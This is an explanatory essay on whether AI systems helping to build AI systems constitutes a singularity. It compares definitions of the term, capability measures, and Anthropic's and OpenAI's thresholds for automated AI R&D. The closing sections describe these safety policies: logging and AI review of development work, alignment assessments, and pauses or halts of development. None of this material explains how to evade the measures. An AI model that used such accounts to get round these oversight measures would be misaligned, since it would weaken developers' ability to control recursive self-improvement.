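# Does AI-Accelerated AI Development Amount to a Singularity?

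## The claim and the concepts needed to judge it

The technological singularity is a disputed term for a break in the course of technological change, which in most versions machines cause by improving themselves. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as Salvaggio notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). For most of the time since, the idea was speculative. AI systems now do a growing share of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, and in 2026 the heads of some AI companies began to say the singularity is here or very near.

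Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given different accounts of how close the singularity is. In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that "we are past the event horizon", borrowing the term for the edge of a black hole. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, notes that Altman was referring to researchers using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By 6 December he was saying on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. His latest statement therefore places the singularity further off than his earlier ones did. Sanders adds that the singularity has no agreed measurable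 threshold, so there is no way to check which statement was right.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its rival, has made the claim more consistently since January 2026. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes him as saying that summer, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoids the word "singularity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "the AI exponential". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that hands more and more of its development work to Claude, then considers an AI system that could design and build its own successor without people. It says, "We are not there yet," and adds that such a system is not inevitable.

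Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI helps develop better AI, which then contributes more. The term covers everything from a programmer's assistant to a laboratory without staff, so it means little until someone states the degree of automation. With that specified, Altman and Anthropic are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Both hold that AI already speeds up AI R&D and that full RSI is still to come. Altman told his December interviewers that he was not very confident full RSI would go well for people. OpenAI and Anthropic also both profit from the belief that their products are about to become far more powerful. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to list its shares in November 2026, aiming at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This is a reason to want outside checks on Anthropic's figures, though it does not make them wrong.

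### Two claims under one word

News reports of Altman's remarks define the singularity differently. ABC News defines it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, defines it as the point where AI drives change faster than people can follow. Claims that AI has reached these two points need separate evidence.

The singularity claim is that AI-accelerated AI development amounts to a singularity. It concerns the rate of progress and what drives it. The tracking claim is that progress is now faster than humans can track. Tracking means knowing, understanding and checking what AI development produces soon enough to act on it. The tracking claim therefore compares two speeds, either of which can change. If capability rose at a steady pace while the same few reviewers faced a hundred times as much machine-written code, tracking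 would fail without any acceleration. Progress might also double in speed while better tools for checking allowed people to keep up.

### How an AI model gets better

A model such as Claude is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts them step by step, first so that the model predicts text well and later so that it succeeds at tasks that people or programs grade. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, and more or better chips provide more of it. Data means the text, code and graded tasks the model trains on. The algorithms are the design of the network, the rule for adjusting the numbers, and the mix and order of the data.

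A better training recipe reaches the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability has fallen since an earlier date, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that factor. If a company trains its next model with four times the compute, using a new recipe that needs a third as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold.

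Researchers find better recipes through experiments. They train small models with and without a change, compare them, and try promising changes at a larger scale. This takes research labour and compute, often from the same chips the company needs to train its main model. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with people scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design used in today's leading models, arrive years apart.

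Judging the singularity claim requires distinguishing labour from the other inputs to AI development. AI can replace a programmer and help use chips more efficiently, but it cannot replace the chips. If a company progresses faster because it doubled its stock of chips, its models have improved without any self-improvement.

### Where AI enters, and what people still do

Coding was the first part of AI development to shift to AI. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value.

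Claude has gone from useful to better than people in experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training runs would speed up by that much, but the results are useful for comparing the models with each other and with a skilled human.

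The evidence is thinnest for proposing ideas. In one project, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

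Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's choice 64% of the time. That sample favours the model because it consists of human missteps. At 127 other moments, where the human's move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

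Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives later figures, which are summarised in an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

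People still choose which problems matter, decide which results to trust and recognise when an approach is a dead end. They also review code, and at Anthropic this human review has become a bottleneck. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and the remaining fifth took as long as before, the whole would go five times faster, and improving the automated part further would not make it any faster.

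### Linear, exponential and faster

"Exponential" often serves as a synonym for "accelerating", which causes a good deal of confusion. Here are four quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Rising factor (×2, ×3, ×4, ×5, ×6) | Hyperbolic (5 ÷ (5 − year)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
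| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

In the exponential column, the yearly gain rises from 1 to 16 and the line on an ordinary chart bends sharply upwards, but the growth factor is 2 in every row. Doubling every year for ten years multiplies the quantity about a thousandfold, even though the growth rate never rises. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, so an upward bend shows that the growth rate is rising.

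The last two columns both grow faster than exponentially. The rising-factor column becomes enormous but never reaches infinity, while the hyperbolic column reaches it in year 5. A finite date at which a modelled quantity goes to infinity is a mathematical singularity. In year 4 the hyperbolic column equals 5, the same as the linear column, so a few years of data may provide little evidence about which curve is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to measures of AI capability, including a hyperbola as its "singularity" model.

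A total's growth rate can rise simply because its faster-growing parts come to make up more of it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total looks close to straight on a logarithmic chart, but it grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in the part of 2026 he covers. OpenAI had been growing at 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times. Because Anthropic's share was increasing, the total's growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at the same rate.

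### Two yardsticks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them. An index for mathematics that Epoch AI built for comparison with the ECI shows how merging can work. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The model's chance of a right answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance, and with a = 1 one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the answers and rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero on a scale like this is arbitrary,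 so the 20-point difference doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, and a two-point lead between neighbouring models is weak evidence that one is better. Narrow coverage is a larger problem. Epoch AI cautions that the measures on which it found acceleration, including the ECI, concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and companies have focused their training. Tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI.

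The time horizon has a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a human. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, hired programmers and timed them on a set of tasks. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes a human about eight hours. METR then runs models on the tasks and fits a curve of their success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds and GPT-5 about three hours, which is 5,400 times as long. An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes, and it is the better guide to what one can delegate without review. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model fails half the time on tasks that take a human 12 hours, not that it works for 12 hours.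 The tasks are mostly software engineering with clear criteria of success, so the measure leaves out choosing what to work on, which is the part of AI R&D that people still do. The tasks also limit how long a horizon METR can measure. It could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is near that limit.

The kind of growth a chart appears to show depends on which of the two scales it uses. Anthropic puts the doubling time of the time horizon at about four months, down from seven, which raises yearly growth from about 3.3 times to 8 times. Epoch AI's charts plot the logarithm of the same horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and an exponential curve would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

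### The order of the questions

Judging the singularity claim requires a definition first, because people who mean different things by the word can agree on every number and still disagree about the claim. The definition then needs thresholds chosen before anyone looks at the latest scores, since it is easy to set a threshold just below or just above a known result. Measuring whether progress has sped up is useful only after these steps. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

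More chips or more staff could also produce a doubling, so the next step is to find how much of it AI caused. Even a speed-up caused entirely by AI might happen once and stop. Whether it feeds on itself and whether a mathematical singularity is possible both depend on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one percent. A large change in AI should eventually affect science and the economy, so they provide a check from outside the laboratories. The tracking claim is separate from these questions. Judging it requires evidence from the people who follow AI development about what they know, how much they understand and check, and how late they do so.

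## Choosing a definition of the singularity

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technological change described technological progress in general, rather than machines that improve themselves. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late colleague John von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarks that von Neumann appears to have had normal progress in mind. Vinge wanted to reserve the word for the creation of minds greater than human ones.

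Definitions of the singularity differ in whether they require a mechanism, a rate of change, a level of intelligence, a loss of foresight or a transformation of human life. Von Neumann's version requires a rate of change and a transformation. People could recognise such a transformation only in hindsight. The definition sets no threshold for how much life must change, so someone could argue that the industrial revolution already qualified.

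Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, sorted the later definitions into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He called them accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

### Accelerating change

This school's core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, so people who expect as much change in the future as they have already lived through will underestimate it. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can forecast fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.

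The school's best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* argued that exponential change would lead to a rupture in human history, and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. The merging, which would come through nanotechnology and brain-computer links, is Kurzweil's own addition to the idea, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Welcome to the singularity*.

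A billionfold gain is about thirty doublings, so Kurzweil's singularity can arrive after thirty years of one doubling a year, with no rise in the growth rate. It would be hard to miss, because people's own minds would have changed. Both of his dates are still in the future, and by his definition the singularity has not happened. His forecasts deserve some caution, because he put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010 but some independent estimates are much lower.

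### The event horizon

Vinge's definition starts from a level of intelligence above that of humans, which he thought could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain. He expected a break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He argued that minds able to do this much faster and better than humans would differ from them as humans differ from animals.

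Speed alone would produce only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. By the same reasoning, an AI that does a programmer's work a hundred times faster would not necessarily be able to do anything a programmer cannot.

People would lose foresight because they could not predict what minds smarter than their own would do. Vinge calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky argues that nobody could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as Deep Blue, so the future after the creation of smarter minds is absolutely unpredictable. That conclusion is too strong, because even a weak player can predict that Deep Blue will win. Foresight can therefore fail for some questions but not others. The sign of its loss is that informed forecasters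 make larger errors than they used to, even on shorter-range forecasts. Losing foresight is different from failing to track what AI development has already produced.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The symptoms of its approach, he said, would be that automation reached higher and higher-level jobs, radical ideas spread faster, and the notion of a singularity became commonplace. By his account, many executives could easily be talking about the singularity before it happens. He said it would count against a singularity if computer hardware stopped improving because people could not automate the complex work of designing it.

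### Crossing a horizon without noticing

The school takes its name from black holes. An event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing can return. The singularity, where quantities in the equations become infinite, lies inside it. The blog post *The event horizon is near* argues that Kurzweil's singularity is more like the horizon than the singularity of a black hole, because nothing in it has to be infinite and what matters is that we cannot know what lies beyond it. The post adds that the horizon always appears further down to an observer falling in.

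The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that someone falling into a black hole would glide over the horizon and be cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet to them "everything still seems the same as before". If the comparison with the singularity holds, the fact that daily life seems normal is no evidence that the singularity hasn't begun.

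Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, but added that things were so far "much less weird" than it seemed they should be (Fortune, 2025). An ordinary-looking world fits his claim and its denial equally well. A physicist can calculate where a black hole's event horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI, so the metaphor gives no way to check a claim made with it. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because the systems do not keep learning.

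Altman's remarks in December 2026 suggest that people have not yet lost the ability to predict the future. Sanders reports that Altman thinks governments will have to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

### The intelligence explosion

Good's version of the singularity is the one with a mechanism, because he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, on principles he did not try to guess. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

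This school's strong claim is that each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Such an explosion is therefore easier to recognise from inside than a loss of foresight. Someone with access to an AI company's records could see whether AI designs the successive models, whether each gain is as large as the last, and whether progress keeps speeding up when staff and chips do not increase.

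In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes Good's mechanism, the intelligence explosion, as the core sense of "singularity". He distinguishes it from a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. An intelligence explosion in the core sense can stop at a physical limit.

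### Where the schools contradict one another

The core claims of the three schools support each other, but Yudkowsky shows that the strong claims do not. Suppose someone predicts what machines will be like in 2099 by extending today's curve for computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can make such a prediction. The intelligence-explosion school holds that the prediction is too low, because progress will speed up once machines do the research.

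The same data can therefore support one school and count against another. If a good measure of AI capability stayed on its exponential curve for ten more years, Kurzweil's method would look sound and an intelligence explosion would look unlikely. A sharp upward bend would suggest the reverse. The doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR found fits an intelligence explosion better than a smooth exponential, if AI caused it.

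Public claims often mix the schools. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) quotes Vinge on discarded models. But Clark defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up. This definition omits greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge called the essence of the singularity. Clark then predicts that science as a whole will speed up in the coming years. This is a reasonable forecast for someone who believes in accelerating change, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all models have failed.

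Clark stated a definition. A few months earlier, the scientist Gary Marcus had complained that none of the chief executives announcing the singularity had said what they meant, according to The Week. Kahn reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in a letter that the world entered the singularity on 1 January 2026, but also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

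### The economists' version

Economists who write about a singularity usually mean a sharp and lasting acceleration in economic growth. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, but in less than three years at 30%. Some economists go further and model output that becomes infinite at a finite date. William Nordhaus has proposed tests of whether an economic singularity is near.

This definition requires output to grow fast enough, whether or not the machines are smarter than people. National accounts would show the growth after a delay. An economic singularity could lag far behind an intelligence explosion, because even if an AI designs a better power station, building it still takes time.

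The dispute among economists is about research productivity, the amount of progress that a given research effort yields. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* presents the evidence that it is falling sharply, which seems to weaken forecasts in which research speeds up further research. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply that falling productivity need not prevent explosive growth. If AI can do the work of people, an economy can increase its workforce by building more machines, and growth can still be self-reinforcing as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

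In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the economic claims from the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion. He thinks it should be uncontroversial that the explosion will not happen, but he says the weaker economic claims, though highly contentious, merit serious consideration.

### Good's argument and its gap

Good's argument takes only a few lines. With one unstated step filled in from Chalmers, it runs as follows:

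1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to every machine after that. The result is an intelligence explosion.

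The argument implies an endless series of better machines, but it doesn't establish how much better each machine is than the last or how long each takes to make. The improvements therefore need not come ever faster, so the argument doesn't show that there would be an explosion.

Good's premises are true in all four of the following cases, but capability grows very differently in each. Suppose the starting capability is 1 and the first new machine is 10% better. If each later gain is half as large as the one before (5%, 2.5% and so on), every machine improves on its designer, but none ever gets more than about 21% above the start. In the other three cases every gain is 10%, so capability passes 100 after 49 generations. If each generation takes a year, that takes 49 years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% longer than the last because improvements are harder to find, it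 takes about a thousand years, and capability grows linearly. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all the generations fit into two years.

### Chalmers's repair

Chalmers partly fills this gap by stating the assumption about gains explicitly. He uses "AI+" to mean an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The second premise depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

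Let G measure some capacity of a system, and let G′ be the highest value of G that the system can give to a system it creates. The capacity is self-amplifying if people can create a system with a higher G than their own and if, whenever one system has a higher G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. If the first new system has δ times the human level of G, the next can have at least δ² times that level, and the nth at least δⁿ times. With δ = 1.1, this is the series that passes 100 after 49 generations. The second condition, the proportionality thesis, rules out the series that stalls at 21%.

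Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves open how long each generation of AI takes to build the next. He adds a separate premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain, which should make the later steps quicker. This premise borrows from the "speed explosion" that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Chalmers stresses that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. For today's AI, the premise supports less of a speedup than it seems to, because AI R&D depends on experiments, and an AI researcher that thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish.

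The conclusion also depends on nothing stopping systems from using their capacity to create better ones. Chalmers calls anything that does so a "defeater", such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He considers motivational defeaters, such as the last two, the most likely. The limits on AI that Altman asked for in December would be a motivational defeater. If they worked, the absence of an intelligence explosion would not show that Good was wrong about what machines can do.

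### The main objections

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reject Altman's claim, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity. As The Week summarises their argument, AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do.

Chalmers argued in 2010 that the argument for a singularity doesn't require general intelligence if some narrower capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself. But he concedes that people care about other capacities, such as doing science or making peace, and these will explode only if they rise along with the self-amplifying one. A runaway improvement in programming alone would not produce Good's machine, which surpasses people at everything.

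Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. He points out that if it works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. A "10% increase in intelligence" therefore means little without a specified scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index cannot provide such a percentage.

Thorstad disputes the proportionality thesis itself. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, cannot show that large gains continue over many generations. The comparison also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may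 have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect the gains to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI will not remove it.

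Chalmers could fall back on a weaker thesis, since he needs the gains to stay proportionate only until AI++ arrives and only for one type of system. But even a slow decline in the gains can limit growth severely. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 5% smaller than the last, capability levels off at about seven times the starting level, far short of a hundred times. Only data on successive generations of models, not philosophical argument, can establish whether real gains in AI R&D shrink at such a rate.

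Another of Thorstad's objections has held up less well. He wrote in 2024 that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in performance in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction, and he asked his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is such a measure, at least for software. But past growth does not show that growth will last, which was his main point.

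### A definition that admits too much

The loosest definition of the singularity in use is that technology has begun to help improve technology. ABC News's definition, the threshold at which AI can improve itself, comes close to this. Such a definition is too broad because older tools also helped improve technology.

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run. Many compilers can translate their own code. Suppose programmers write a new compiler whose translations run 20% faster than those of the old one. They build it with the old compiler, then run it on its own code, which produces a copy that runs 20% faster. The program has improved itself, but only once, because running the faster copy on the same code produces an identical copy.

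Chip-design software is a harder case because its loop kept going. Engineers use it to lay out new chips, and those chips run the next version of the software. In 1993, Vinge counted computer-aided design among the tools that free people from most low-level drudgery. According to Thorstad, the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. But the loop did not sustain itself. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

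By the loosest definition, the singularity began decades before anyone trained a large language model. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* requires AI-driven improvements to be enough to make progress rapid and accelerating, and both examples fail this stricter condition. The improvements might come from software alone, from software and chip technology, or from software, chip technology and chip production. Claude's large share of Anthropic's coding meets the loose definition, but it doesn't establish whether the strict one is met.

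### Which definition to use

The best definition for assessing whether AI-accelerated AI development amounts to a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, which Chalmers treats as the core sense of the term. It is about AI improving AI, and people can check its predictions while the process is under way. Accelerating change, by contrast, could continue even if no AI were used in research, and the event horizon may be impossible to recognise. Self-sustaining acceleration is the nearest measurable sign of an intelligence explosion, but to count as one, it would also have to last long enough to take AI far beyond human ability.

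Thorstad gives a useful rule for any definition: a singularity hypothesis should specify a quantity whose growth will accelerate and the discontinuity in human history that will result. Steady exponential growth may not qualify as a singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most writers on the intelligence explosion have envisioned faster growth.

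| Definition | What it requires | Observable sign | Recognisable from inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam recalled | Accelerating progress and the end of familiar human life | Institutions and ways of living do not carry on | Only in retrospect |
| Kurzweil | Exponential change, and a billionfold gain in intelligence through merging with AI | Technology stays on the forecast curve and people augment their own minds | Yes |
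| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, followed by a loss of foresight | AI surpasses the best people in general, and informed forecasts fail sooner and by more | Uncertain; it may surprise even the researchers involved |
| Good | A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work and designs better machines | AI designs a series of successors, each better than the last | Yes, with access to AI companies' records |
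| Chalmers, core sense | Good's mechanism, with proportionate gains until AI is far beyond human level | Gains do not shrink from one generation to the next | Yes, after several generations |
| Chalmers, strict sense | Speed and intelligence that go to infinity | None that is conclusive; a rising growth rate is only consistent with it | No |
| Economists | A sharp and lasting rise in the growth of output | Output doubles in years instead of decades | Yes, with a delay |
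| Loosest | Technology that helps improve technology | Tools contribute to better tools | Yes, but compilers already qualify |

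## Setting thresholds that development could cross

Good's definition describes an outcome, a series of machines that each design a better one. To test for it while it is under way, people need to set a measurable threshold in advance, one whose crossing would be evidence that the process has begun. They must decide what to measure, what to compare it with, how big the difference must be, how long it must last and what must have caused it. A claim such as "This company's best ECI score rose twice as fast this year as in 2024, mainly because AI did the research" specifies all of these, unlike "AI progress has become much faster", so people who disagree about the singularity could still agree on whether the claim is true.

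AI companies set most of the thresholds now in use, and they intended them as early warnings. A company wants time to strengthen security and oversight after a threshold is crossed, so the threshold has to be well short of the event it warns about.

### Automation, pace and compression

Automation thresholds are defined by how much of the work AI does. The highest is an AI that can build its own successor unaided. Full automation would not necessarily speed up progress, since AI could replace every researcher at a company and still take as long over each project. Progress can also speed up long before automation is complete. METR (2026) argued in May that the case for low risk in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked "substantial AI R&D acceleration before its full automation". METR still agreed, based on evidence from outside the report, that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating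 research was very low.

A threshold for pace compares the current rate of progress with an earlier one. Anyone with the test scores can calculate the ratio, but it doesn't show why the rate changed.

One way to describe a faster pace is by the time it saves. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration, "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

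Compression needs specific numbers before it can serve as a threshold, because the definition covers a wide range of speeds. Two years of progress in eleven months is 2.2 times the normal pace, while five years in one month is 60 times. Chan and colleagues probably mean much more than 2.2 times, since they describe a qualitative shift from largely steady progress. One of their scenarios is a tenfold pace, at which a year's progress takes about five weeks.

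The words "would otherwise take" also mean that the baseline is current progress without AI, not past progress. Suppose new ideas become harder to find, so a company that used to gain 20 points a year on some index would now gain only 10 without AI. If AI keeps the company at 20, it progresses twice as fast as it otherwise would, but no faster than before.

Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. Jack Clark, a co-author, could hold this view and still tell the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, because his definition of the singularity does not require an intelligence explosion.

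### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The version in force since 8 July has a threshold for automated R&D, which Anthropic's models can reach by either of two routes. One is automation: the models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

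- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
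- Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean achieving two years' growth in one, an 81-fold increase rather than an 18-fold one. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve 27-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

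Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times. It introduced a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024, then split it in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 version expressed the doubling as compression, and Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April after readers pointed out that it could be clearer. In July Anthropic excluded the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown, as in the company that stays at 20 points a year, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. The exclusion fits Anthropic's aim of capturing "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

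Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. At this level Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI analyse the logs, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that outside experts review. It also recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone. It promises to delay development only if it clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet show that it has contained the risk, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It says it might pause in other cases too.

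OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then have stricter security controls in place. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

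The Critical level is "fully automated AI R&D", which OpenAI equates with recursive self-improvement. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would meet it. A model would also meet it by causing a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, if it could sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

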